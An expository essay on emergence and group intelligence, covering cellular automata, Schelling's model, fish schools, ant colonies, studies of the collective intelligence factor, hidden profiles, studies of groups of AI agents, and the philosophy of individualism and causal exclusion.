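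In the Game of Life, some outcomes can be worked out from the rules without running the game, while others were found by running it. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. If the only cells that are on are four forming a square, each has three neighbours on, so all four stay on. No cell outside the square touches more than two of them, so none turns on, and the square lasts for ever. Running the game showed that five cells in a shape called the R-pentomino keep changing for 1,103 steps before they settle into still or blinking patterns and a few gliders. But it is hard to show that a property can be derived only by simulation, since there may be a shortcut that nobody has found yet.

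### Neighbours who would accept a mixed street

The economist Thomas Schelling moved coins around a board to study how neighbourhoods divide, and published his model in 1971. This version is small enough to work by hand. Six people of type A and six of type B live on a grid of 16 houses, four of them empty. A person's neighbours are the people in adjoining houses, including diagonally. People are content if at least half their neighbours are of their own type. Discontented people take turns, row by row from the top left, moving to the empty house where the largest share of neighbours would be of their own type. A dot marks an empty house.

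| Start | End | End, if people take turns in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| A B A B | B B · A | · · A A |
| B · · A | B · A A | B B · A |
| · B A · | B B A A | B B A A |
| B A B A | B · · A | B B · A |

The A in the top left corner has two neighbours, both Bs, and moves to the right-hand end of the third row, where three of its four neighbours are As. The B that was beside it was discontented, with one B among its three neighbours, but now has one among two and stays. The other A in the top row moves down to the second row. That leaves the B in the top right corner with only two neighbours, both As, so it moves to the top left corner. Two people in the bottom row then move, and after five moves everyone is content.

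On average, 39% of a person's neighbours were of their own type at the start and 89% at the end, although nobody asked for more than half. Part of the rise comes from the rule that a discontented person moves to the best house available, not merely an acceptable one. An observer who saw only the final map might wrongly conclude that these people refuse to live in mixed neighbourhoods.

If people take their turns in the opposite order, starting from the bottom right, there are again five moves and the average rises to 86%. The types end up on the same sides as before, but different houses are empty. On a grid the size of a city, someone would probably have to run the model to find out which houses would be empty, but could rely on earlier runs to predict whether the types would separate. Rizi makes the general point that coarse descriptions often predict an emergent pattern without tracking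 every detail. For a version in which people live around a ring, mathematicians have also proved limits on the average length of the uniform stretches that form, so that part of the model's behaviour no longer has to be found by simulation.

### When more communication makes a group worse

Hutchins used simulation to ask whether a group does better when its members communicate more. Each member was a small network of linked hypotheses. Some hypotheses supported one another, others excluded one another, and evidence made some more or less likely. A good interpretation was consistent with itself and with the evidence (Hutchins, 2020, *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction*, a blog reprint of an extract from *Cognition in the Wild*).

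According to Hunt's *Shared Understanding*, a student review of this research, Hutchins varied who communicated with whom, about what, when, and how persuasively. Without communication, networks could reach different interpretations if they differed in their links, evidence or starting state. In *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), Hutchins describes restarting the same community with more persuasive communication each time. The networks moved faster each time to one of the two interpretations, though not all to the same one, and then hardly responded to further evidence.

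Hutchins calls this confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) defines it as a tendency to seek out and trust information that fits what one already believes. According to Hunt, Hutchins concluded that a group's confirmation bias depends strongly on how the group divides its work, not on its members' initial biases.

Hutchins also gave one network authority over the rest. When it received input from all the others, and they received none from one another, its interpretation followed the overall weight of theirs and could change. *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (Hutchins, 2020) contrasts this with an authority that receives no input from the others, whose decision is an individual's however widely the others have searched. Hutchins mentions a ship collision in which the right interpretation arose within the group but never reached the person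 in charge.

Hutchins's extracts describe groups that settle too fast, but not necessarily on the wrong answer. *Modelling the Dynamics of Team Sensemaking* (Smart and Shadbolt, 2012) describes a similar simulation in which the group does get it wrong. Four simulated agents with identical links had to decide whether an animal was a cat or a bird. The table adds up the agents' starting activations.

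| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a cat (fur, meowing) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Evidence for a bird (feathers) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prior expectation of a bird | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Smart and Shadbolt ran each condition 50 times, with 20 rounds per run. Without communication, A and B settled on "cat", D settled on "bird", and C stayed undecided. Exchanges every fourth round made little difference, except that A and B ended up less confident. With exchanges in every round, all four quickly settled on "bird", although the evidence taken together favours a cat. In runs of 30 rounds, exchanges in rounds 1 to 5 also led all four to "bird", but exchanges in rounds 16 to 20 produced much the same result as no communication.

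The last row of the table suggests why. All four agents started with the same expectation, and their four expectations together outweigh the evidence for a cat. If agents exchange activations before the evidence has had time to affect them, that one guess counts four times. Smart and Shadbolt think the expectation explains only part of the result, because the result was the same when agents passed on only their beliefs about fur, feathers and sounds. But an agent that expects a bird also gives more weight to feathers, so the expectation could still have spread through those beliefs.

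Other models show a similar trade-off between speed and thoroughness. *Mandevillian Intelligence* (2018) describes a simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman in which agents search for good solutions to a problem and copy any neighbour who has a better one. It reports that groups in which everyone saw everyone else's solutions did better in the short run than sparsely connected groups but worse in the long run, because they stopped searching too early.

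However, such results depend on the model's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, re-examined well-known models in which scientific communities seemed to benefit from sparser connections, and found that the benefit did not hold up when they changed the parameters. A simulation shows what follows from particular rules and numbers, so it cannot establish whether a real ship's crew communicates too much.

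### Fish that find the shade together

Schelling and Hutchins chose the rules their members followed, but Andrew Berdahl, Colin Torney, Iain Couzin and colleagues had to discover the rules followed by golden shiners, small freshwater fish that like the dark. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes how they put between 1 and 256 shiners in a tank under a moving pattern of light, with bright edges, a dark centre and small dark patches that drifted at random, and tracked the fish with software.

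Large groups followed the dark region as it moved, while single fish and small groups lost track of it. A single shiner swam faster in bright water than in dark water, but did not necessarily turn towards the dark.

Two fish are enough to show how such a rule can steer a school. Suppose they swim side by side, 10 cm apart, and the left one, in darker water, swims at 4 cm a second while the right one swims at 6. After one second the right fish is 2 cm ahead. If both turn to stay abreast, they turn about 11 degrees to the left, towards the dark. Neither fish has compared the light in two places, which a lone shiner seems unable to do, but the school has, because its members are in different places and try to stay together.

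This differs from the jury theorem, where every voter must already be right more often than not. Princeton University contrasts the shiners with a 1907 study in which the combined guesses of 787 people came very close to the weight of an ox. Each of those people had some idea of the answer, whereas a single shiner has no estimate to contribute.

Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, repeated the test with schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128, running five five-minute trials at each size. They agreed that shiners find the dark collectively, without sensing the gradient individually, but they found no significant effect of school size (a difference as large as theirs would arise by chance about 18% of the time). They suggested that their largest schools were too big for the dark spot, partly because their fish were longer than those in the original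 test (5.3 cm against 4.9 cm). Since their smallest school had 16 members, they could not test the improvement from one fish to a small group. Small schools of rummy-nose tetras, which can sense the gradient individually, outperformed small schools of shiners.

Puckett and colleagues then used simulation to derive a school's behaviour from individual rules. Each simulated fish swims at a speed that rises linearly with brightness. Its direction is the sum of two parts: a social direction, which keeps it near its neighbours and aligned with them, and the direction of the darkest nearby water, multiplied by a weight w. Setting w to zero makes the simulated fish like the shiner. Raising w improves the school's tracking, but if w is too high, the school spreads out and eventually breaks up.

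Researchers cannot observe the social part of these rules in a fish that swims alone. In *Tuning social interactions' strength drives collective response to light intensity*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2023) analysed the paths of single tetras and of groups under different levels of light, measured how two fish respond to each other, and used the results in a model of the group.

### Ants that ignore a decoy

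Colonies of small *Temnothorax* ants send out scouts to find a new nest, and experimenters can offer them artificial ones. Suppose nest A is darker, which these ants like, and nest B has a better entrance. A decoy nest resembles B but is brighter inside, so it is clearly worse than B. Compared with A, the decoy has a better entrance but is too bright. People and animals that compare the options often start to favour B when the decoy is added, although A and B are unchanged.

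Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports a test in which 26 colonies split roughly equally between options A and B. The decoys had no effect, although a test of that size could have missed a small one. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) found in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* that decoys shifted the choices of single ants but not those of colonies.

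Single ants and whole colonies also differ in how quickly they choose. When two nests are nearly equal, picking the worse one does little harm, so it makes sense to decide quickly. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that single ants, like humans, took longer when the nests were similar, whereas colonies decided faster.

A simplified colony shows how this is possible. Most scouts visit only one site, and a scout starts leading others there sooner if the site is good. Suppose the number of ants recruiting for a good site doubles every 10 minutes, and the number recruiting for a slightly worse one doubles every 12. If each site starts with one recruiter, after an hour the good site has 64 and the other has 32, although no ant has compared the two. A decoy attracts some recruiters of its own, but it does not change any scout's opinion of the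 other two sites.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this contrast by measuring decision times. Single ants fitted a model in which they weigh options against each other, so choosing between two takes longer than accepting one. Colonies fitted a model in which they assess options side by side and act when any one is good enough, so an extra option speeds up the decision. A reservation about all these comparisons is that a lone ant has to do a job that ants normally share.

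### What "unpredictable" can mean

Someone who says that nobody could predict what a group will do may mean that studying its members in isolation is not enough, that prediction requires simulating the group, or that no method could predict it.

The experiments support the claim about isolation well. A lone shiner's behaviour does not show that a school will find the shade, a decoy sways a lone ant's choice but not its colony's, and equally good voters can form groups that are right 80% or 98% of the time. Hutchins's simulation does not support anything stronger, because he obtained his groups' behaviour by running networks whose rules and connections he had written himself. Researchers who measure pairs of fish to model a school are in effect assuming that C. D. Broad was wrong to think that even studying the parts in other wholes would not help.

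Computer science supports the claim about simulation, as does the lack of known formulas. Computer scientists have proved that working out the state of the Game of Life after a given number of steps is, in general, as hard as any calculation of comparable length. A general shortcut would therefore allow all such calculations to be sped up enormously by sharing them among many processors, which most experts doubt is possible. These results concern exact details and worst cases, so shortcuts may still exist for predicting a coarse feature, such as whether Schelling's types will separate.

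The best evidence that no method could give the answer comes from proofs about idealised systems. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as the parts of a computer, with streams of gliders as signals. For any program, one can lay out a pattern that turns on a particular cell if and only if the program stops. So no method can determine, for every pattern, whether a given cell will ever turn on. In 2009 the physicist Mile Gu and colleagues proved a related result about the large-scale properties of an infinite lattice of magnets, and linked it to Anderson's *More Is Different*.

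These proofs apply only weakly to real groups because they assume unlimited space. Schelling's 12 people can occupy the 16 houses in only 1,681,680 ways. Allowing for whose turn it is, every run must settle or start repeating within about 27 million turns, and a laptop can work through all those turns. Larger finite groups can have far too many states for anyone to check, which makes prediction impractical but not impossible in Turing's sense. For example, the opinions of 101 people who each hold one of two views have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ combinations.

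The proofs also rule out only a single method that works for every starting pattern and for all time. Someone can still run the rules to predict a particular group, or to find out what any group will do in its next thousand steps. Even where no general method exists, each step follows from the cells and their neighbours, so undecidability gives no reason to think the whole adds anything to its parts.

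Chance also limits what can be derived from the rules. The jury theorem gives the probability of a right verdict, but not which verdict a particular jury will reach. With human groups, the bigger obstacle is that nobody has a list of the rules their members follow, and people change those rules, sometimes because they have heard a forecast of their behaviour.

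## Do members' abilities, measured alone, predict how well a group does?

Nobody has a full list of the rules people follow in groups, but researchers can test people one at a time, then test them as a group and see how well the individual scores predict the group's. The result depends on the task and on what they compare the group with.

### What to compare a group with

Suppose three people try puzzles of the same kind alone. Ines solves 60% of them, Jack 50% and Kofi 30%, an average of 47%. Working together they solve 70%, which beats both the average and Ines. But if a right answer convinces everyone as soon as one person says it, the trio should solve every puzzle that at least one of them could solve. If their successes are independent, that is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7), or 86% of the puzzles, so the group falls short of this standard.

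The psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in the 1970s that the right standard depends on how the task combines people's contributions.

| Kind of task | Example | What to expect from the trio |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | a puzzle with an obvious answer once someone says it | 86% |
| Everyone must succeed | a job that any one person's slip would ruin | 9% |
| Contributions add up | moving boxes | the sum of what each could move |
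| Contributions average out | guessing a weight | a smaller error than a typical member's |

If one slip ruins the job, multiplying the members' solo scores gives a predicted success rate of 9% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09). A trio that succeeds 20% of the time does more than twice as well as that, but worse than Kofi alone. Steiner used the term "potential productivity" for the best result a group could achieve with its members' resources. He attributed any shortfall to "process losses", such as poor coordination or people trying less hard when they work with others.

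Comparing a group with its best member is hard because the top score on a test is partly luck. Suppose three people can each solve half of all puzzles. On a test of ten, the top scorer will average about 6.3 by luck alone. A group that only matches that score is already doing better than the 5 that any of the three would average on a fresh test.

Comparing groups with their members is also different from comparing groups with each other. A group could do better than most other groups on every task and still do worse than its own best member. The review *Collective intelligence in teams* treats these as separate lines of research, one on "synergy" and one on a general ability that some groups have more of than others.

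### A general ability for groups

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call what the tests have in common *g*, for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a group counterpart, which they called *c*.

Researchers gave 120 people an intelligence test and had them work in 40 randomly formed groups of three for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

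Trios that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, here about 8%. Woolley and colleagues extracted *c* using factor analysis, which finds the weighted total of the task scores that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible. This total captured 43% of the variation on the five tasks, and the next factor captured 18%. For individuals, *g* usually captures 30 to 50%.

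The 43% is less impressive than it sounds because it mostly restates the average correlation between tasks. If every pair of five tasks correlates at r, the first factor captures (1 + 4r)/5 of the variation, which is 20% when the tasks are uncorrelated and 42% when r is 0.28. With ten tasks that correlated just as strongly, it would capture only 35%. The factor also accounts for about 74% of the variation on the visual puzzles but only 14% on brainstorming.

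Still, *c* predicted which trios would do well at checkers, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for that of the most intelligent member. These figures are rough because there were only 40 groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.72 for *c* and from about −0.14 to 0.47 for average intelligence.

In a second study, 152 groups of two to five people finished with an architectural design task. Another 63 people did the task alone, and their intelligence correlated with their results at 0.33. For the groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and the group's result was 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

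A rough calculation suggests that intelligence could matter as much in a group as it does for a person working alone. Suppose that an extra point of average intelligence helps a group exactly as much as an extra point helps an individual, and that everything else varies as much between groups as between individuals. Group averages differ less than individual scores do, because high and low scores partly cancel. In randomly formed groups of 3.8 people, the average size in this study, a correlation of 0.33 would therefore shrink to about 0.18, which is consistent with the result. Average intelligence would still be a poor guide to which group will do best, and *c* was a better one.

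Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and at 0.19 with the highest score in the group. Woolley and colleagues found three stronger correlations:

- 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity, which they measured by asking people to judge emotions from photographs of eyes;
- −0.41 with how unevenly the members took turns to speak, recorded by badges that some of the groups wore;
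- 0.23 with the proportion of women, largely because the women scored higher on the test of social sensitivity.

Social sensitivity is an individual trait, and the researchers measured it by testing members one by one. The study therefore doesn't prove that a group's ability has little to do with its members, though people often cite it as proof. The turn-taking is the only factor that nobody could have known before the group met.

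### Is there a group factor at all?

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that the correlations were inflated because some groups seemed to be making little effort, and because the groups were nested within larger units, so their results were not fully independent.

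A hypothetical case shows how much a few uninterested groups could matter. Suppose the tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten isn't trying and scores two standard deviations below the others on everything. The tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, almost the average in the 2010 study, though this doesn't mean it happened there. Effort may also be part of group ability, and Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, counts it among the processes that make a group collectively intelligent. If some groups get more effort out of the same people, that is a real difference between groups, but low effort from people who were bored in the laboratory tells us nothing about group ability.

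Before Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, other researchers had got different results. In three studies of 26 to 40 groups each, Bates and Gupta found that the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that social sensitivity, turn-taking and the proportion of women had no significant relationship with *c*. The LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports that no general factor appeared when groups worked by text chat. The members' intelligence did not predict the groups' results either, though it did predict how individuals did on the same tasks. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, had found a general factor both online and face to face.

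*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled the studies that tested how well *c* and members' average IQ each predicted performance on a separate final task. The correlation was 0.26 for *c*, over 857 groups, and 0.06 for average IQ, over 366 groups, with a margin from −0.08 to 0.20. Neither correlation is strong, and the second is hard to reconcile with three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which put the correlation with average IQ at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues also found that every attempt to reproduce *c* by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed wholly or in part.

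The two sides may disagree because they used different tests. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several factors on tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity. When Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. Both the individual and the collective scores predicted the students' marks for group assignments, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47.

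The largest body of evidence for *c* comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and one factor accounted for 44% of the variation. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by its members' individual skill and then its composition. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Woolley works, group process was about twice as important as skill.

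The analysis covers only studies that used one laboratory's test battery, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out, and only about half of them had been published. On Riedl and colleagues' figures, the best single predictor of a group's ability is how much each member does and how well the group uses its members' skills. The test software records this while the group is doing the tasks. It can therefore help explain a group's score, but someone who has only tested the members alone can't use it to predict the score before the group meets.

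Even Woolley's collaborators no longer describe *c* as a single undivided ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and found that a general factor with three factors beneath it, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than a single factor, especially in groups that had worked together for some time.

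Some newer evidence again supports individual ability as a predictor. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of people reasoning, vocabulary and number tasks with definite answers. They had predicted that social sensitivity would add nothing once they allowed for ability and confidence, but the title of their paper, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, goes on to list equal parts ability and confidence with "a pinch of social sensitivity". Pairs have fewer coordination problems than larger groups, so ability may well matter more in them.

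### When groups beat their best member

None of this shows whether a group does better than its most capable member would have done alone. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested that in an experiment published in 2021. They had 1,200 people assign imaginary students to rooms, aiming for the greatest total satisfaction while following rules about which students could not live near each other. Adding students, rooms and rules makes the problem harder without changing its type. Everyone first worked alone, and the researchers then randomly assigned people to work in groups or continue alone.

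On complex versions of the problem, but not on simple ones, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. Efficiency here means solution quality relative to time taken. The groups' solutions were better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals. Complexity plausibly mattered because talking takes about as long whether the problem is easy or hard, while the benefit of several people trying different arrangements grows with the number of possible arrangements.

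In a later experiment, Almaatouq and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the make-up of groups. They objected that most research tests only whether a characteristic has any effect, not how much of a group's performance it explains. Average skill, variety of skill and social perceptiveness all predicted performance, but average skill mattered more than everything else combined.

This conflicts with the 2010 study less than it seems to, because skill here meant skill at the kind of task the group did. An intelligence test is a weak predictor of how well one person will do at checkers or typing, and so of how well three people will do together. On this evidence, testing people alone predicts a group's performance fairly well when the solo test closely resembles the group's task, and poorly when it doesn't.

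### Facts that stay with one member

Even a perfect test of each member alone can mislead when members share some information and the rest is divided among them. Suppose three people on a committee must choose between two candidates, Lee and Moss. All three know the same four points in Lee's favour, but each knows a different two of the six points in Moss's favour. Each of them sees Lee ahead by four points to two, although the full list favours Moss by six to four.

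Psychologists call this a hidden profile. However clever the members are, each one tested alone chooses Lee, and a majority vote would too. If they pooled their facts, they would choose Moss. Like Ann and Ben with the password, the committee has distributed knowledge that no single member has.

Discussion may not correct this, because points that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose that each person mentions any given point she knows with probability 0.3. Three people could raise each point about Lee, so it has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³). Only one person could raise each point about Moss, so it has a 30% chance. On average, each member leaves the meeting knowing four points for Lee and 3.2 for Moss (her own two, plus 0.3 × 4), and still prefers Lee. For Moss to come out ahead on average, members would have to raise more than half of the points that only they know.

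Garold Stasser and William Titus proposed this kind of explanation in 1985, after an experiment in which groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When everyone read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the strongest record. When the researchers divided the same facts so that each student saw a description slanted against that candidate, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate. The students mostly discussed what they all already knew and what supported the choices they had come in with.

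Later experiments have confirmed this. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

Researchers design these problems so that the shared facts favor the wrong answer. In ordinary life shared facts often favor the right one, so the experiments can't show how often real committees make this mistake. The experiments do show that a group can fail at a task even when its members together have all the knowledge it requires. A transactive memory system may help, since people who know who is likely to have which facts can ask for them.

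### Groups whose members are copies

Researchers cannot test exactly the same person alone and in a group, because the first test leaves the person more practised or more tired for the second. With language models, the programs behind chatbots, they can test one copy alone and put fresh, identical copies in a group.

*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the group's performance by that of a single model given the same total computing. Suppose one model solves 60% of a set of problems, five copies that discuss each problem solve 75%, and a single copy with five times the computing solves 78%. The ratio is 75/78, or 0.96, so the group did better than one model with a fifth of its computing but slightly worse than one model with the same amount. The same comparison makes sense for people, because a committee of five that meets for an hour uses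 as much working time as one person who spends five hours on the question.

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as collectively intelligent only if it does better than its best member alone. It tested MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents, which are language models that read and post on their own. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary users and posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Two models that commonly power such agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions correctly when working alone. On MoltBook, four questions (about 0.2%) received a correct answer.

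The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the two models working alone got five and seven right. At least one commenter was right on four, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three. These numbers are too small to say whether discussion helped or hurt, and the same two models got three and six right when Li and colleagues ran them on these questions in another part of the study. Li and colleagues also gave nine models the comments as extra reading, with explicit answers removed. Three did better with them, five did worse and one did the same.

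They then posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems with the necessary figures scattered among several comments. Ninety-three got no reply. On the other ten, 11 of the 12 agents that attempted an answer were right. The task resembles a hidden profile but is much easier, because all the figures were already on the page and none of them pointed to a wrong answer. People in the committee experiments had to bring up facts that nobody else could see. Even a game in which each agent only had to post the next number in a sequence got no reply on 35 of 50 tries.

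The study is good evidence that a huge number of capable agents does not automatically become a capable group. It is much weaker evidence of how well models do when they work together.

In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (August 2026), Lu, Meng and colleagues argue that the pattern of contact among agents on MoltBook limits their collective intelligence. A few very active agents dominate the discussions. The study scored how similar the members of each discussion were in the number of discussions they joined overall, with 1 meaning they had all joined the same number. MoltBook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference.

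Lu and colleagues simulated the spread of a custom among 100 agents to test whether the pattern of contact matters. When 5% started with the custom and agents met in pairs, it spread to about 91%. When they met in groups of three, it almost died out from a 5% start but spread to 97% from a 15% start. They attribute this contrast to the structure of contact. But the agents also followed different rules. In pairs, a single contact could pass on the custom, while in groups of three an agent could adopt it only if both companions already had. The simulation therefore does not separate the effect of who meets whom from that of how agents respond. It also measured agreement on a custom, not success at a task, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

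Their last experiment bears most directly on whether members' properties predict a group's behaviour. They filled the same discussion groups with each of 22 language models in turn and asked the models to debate a rule about stating how confident they were. How equally members participated was almost the same for every model, as expected, because the researchers had decided who would talk to whom. But the outcomes were very different. Under identical conditions, nearly every copy of GPT-5.4 ended up supporting the rule, and almost no copy of GLM-5 did.

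Nobody could run that experiment on people, since it replaces every member of a group at once and leaves the arrangement unchanged. The large effect of the swap may not carry over to people either. Copies of one model share their leanings and mistakes, so a slight tendency in one copy can become the whole group's position. People differ more from one another, and they have reasons to reply that agents on MoltBook lack. For example, the plotter would soon confront a sailor who ignored the signal to take a bearing.

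## Does the group level cause or explain anything that the individual level leaves out?

A perfect forecast of what a group will do does not necessarily explain why the group does it. For example, a log of the three clerks' pencil strokes does not explain why Tuesday went better than Monday. If a description of the group can supply the missing explanation, the next question is whether any feature of the group also causes anything, or whether only the members do.

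Suppose the jet engine maker employs one night inspector to examine turbine blades. Under its hiring policy, when such a post falls vacant, the personnel office must advertise it and a manager must appoint a qualified applicant within a month. In March the inspector retires, and Dana in the personnel office advertises the post. Lena, Tomas and Ruth, all qualified, apply, and Owen, who manages inspection, picks Lena. Why does the company have a night inspector again in April? We can answer by citing the policy, without naming anyone, or by describing what Dana, Owen and Lena thought and did.

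### Explanations that stop at individuals

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that only facts about individuals properly explain what happens in groups and societies. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, quotes a careful version by the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins. Watkins allowed "half-way" explanations of one large-scale fact by another, such as inflation by full employment. He thought a "rock-bottom" explanation requires deducing the large-scale fact from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. The individuals may be anonymous, described only by typical dispositions.

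Watkins would therefore call the policy a half-way explanation of Lena's arrival. A rock-bottom explanation would mention that Dana knew what her manager expected, Owen wanted someone to check the blades, and Lena needed a job.

Lukes grants that groups consist of people, and that people follow the rules and fill the roles that make up institutions. But he denies that facts about individuals must therefore explain everything about groups. He also asks what counts as a fact about an individual, and gives examples that range from the least social to the most social.

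| Kind of fact | Lukes's examples | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | genes, brain states | activity in Owen's brain as he reads the applications |
| Psychological | aggression, gratification | Lena's pleasure at the news |
| Social, but tied to no institution | cooperation, power, esteem | Dana's respect for Owen |
| Tied to particular institutions | voting, cashing cheques | Owen's appointing Lena |

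An explanation limited to the first three rows cannot even describe what happened. Owen's words to Lena count as an appointment only because a company has a vacant post that he has the authority to fill. An explanation that uses the fourth row can describe this, but it brings in the company's rules and roles, which Lukes says have been "swept under the carpet". He asks why anyone should have to talk about the bank teller but not the bank.

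An individualist could describe Owen's authority as a set of expectations, with Dana, Lena and the payroll clerk all expecting one another to treat his choice as final. This account mentions only people and their thoughts, but some of those thoughts are about posts, managers and the company. Lukes also points out that Watkins includes "situations" and relations between individuals in his explanations, so it is unclear why the doctrine should be called individualism.

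*The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* objects that Lukes turns individualism into a problem about language, which is not how individualist social scientists have usually understood it. Part of Watkins's own aim was to deny that "superhuman agents or factors" are at work in history. People who cite the hiring policy don't think it is an agent, so in this sense the policy is no threat to individualism. But a cause need not be an agent, as when a drought causes a famine, so the policy might still be one of the causes of Lena's arrival.

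### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's argument that the whole has no causing left to do was originally about minds and brains. Here it is for the hiring policy:

1. The policy supervenes on facts about the employees, their relations and their records. It could not differ unless some of these differed.
2. The policy is not identical to the particular facts that underlay it in March, because the company could have had the same policy with different employees.
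3. Those particular facts were enough to bring it about that someone took the post.
4. If one thing is enough to bring about an effect, no distinct thing that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So the policy did not cause anyone to take the post.

Step 4 is the exclusion principle. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's view that a single event can have at most one complete and independent causal explanation. He makes an exception for genuine overdetermination, as when two marksmen hit the same victim at once and either shot alone would have killed him. But the policy and the employees are not like the two marksmen, because the policy could not exist without any employees to carry it out.

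Step 3 is less secure for companies than for brains. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* quotes Kim's version, which says that a physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time. Many philosophers accept this because they think nothing outside the physical world can interfere with it. But many things outside people's minds and actions can interfere with what people think and do. A power cut, for example, could have stopped Dana's advertisement from appearing. Step 3 is plausible only if the facts include computers and electricity as well as people.

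The argument may also rule out causes that an individualist accepts. Dana's belief that she must advertise supervenes on the state of her brain, and her brain could have realised the same belief in other ways. If the policy causes nothing because the employees already cause its supposed effects, then by the same reasoning Dana's belief causes nothing because her neurons do. Critics call this causal drainage, because causation seems to drain away to the lowest level of physics, if there is one.

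Kim answered in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) that exclusion applies to two properties of the same thing, one of which realises the other, and not to a whole and its parts. A table weighing ten kilograms, for example, has causal powers that none of its parts has. By this answer, the company's property of having these employees, related in this way, can cause things that no employee could. Exclusion threatens only the more abstract property of having a hiring policy of a certain kind, which this company shares with many others. So even if Kim is right, the way a group is organised can still have effects.

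### One policy, many forms

The same policy can exist as a printed rule, as an old habit of the personnel office, or as software that posts an advertisement whenever someone resigns. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. Fodor (1974) used it to argue that the special sciences, meaning every science except basic physics, do not reduce to physics. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a "special science"*, quotes his example of monetary exchange. People may hand over wampum or dollar bills, or sign a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but physics has no single category that covers them all, so a law of economics about monetary exchange would not translate into a law of physics.

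By the same reasoning, "companies with this policy rarely leave posts empty" cannot be neatly translated into statements about individuals, because the translation would have to list everything that employees in any such company might think or do to keep the policy going.

Kim replied in 1992 that such a mixed list may not describe a single thing that could have laws. Jade, for example, is two different minerals, so tests on one may reveal little about the other. If hiring policies that run on software keep posts filled for decades, while those that run on habit fail once long-serving staff retire, "hiring policy" would be a poor category for a science of organisations. But if posts stay filled under all three arrangements, there is a pattern that a record of any one company's employees would not reveal. Researchers could find out which is true by comparing companies.

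However, multiple realisation supports step 2 of the exclusion argument, the claim that the policy is not identical to the facts underlying it. Kim relies on that step, so multiple realisation does not refute the argument.

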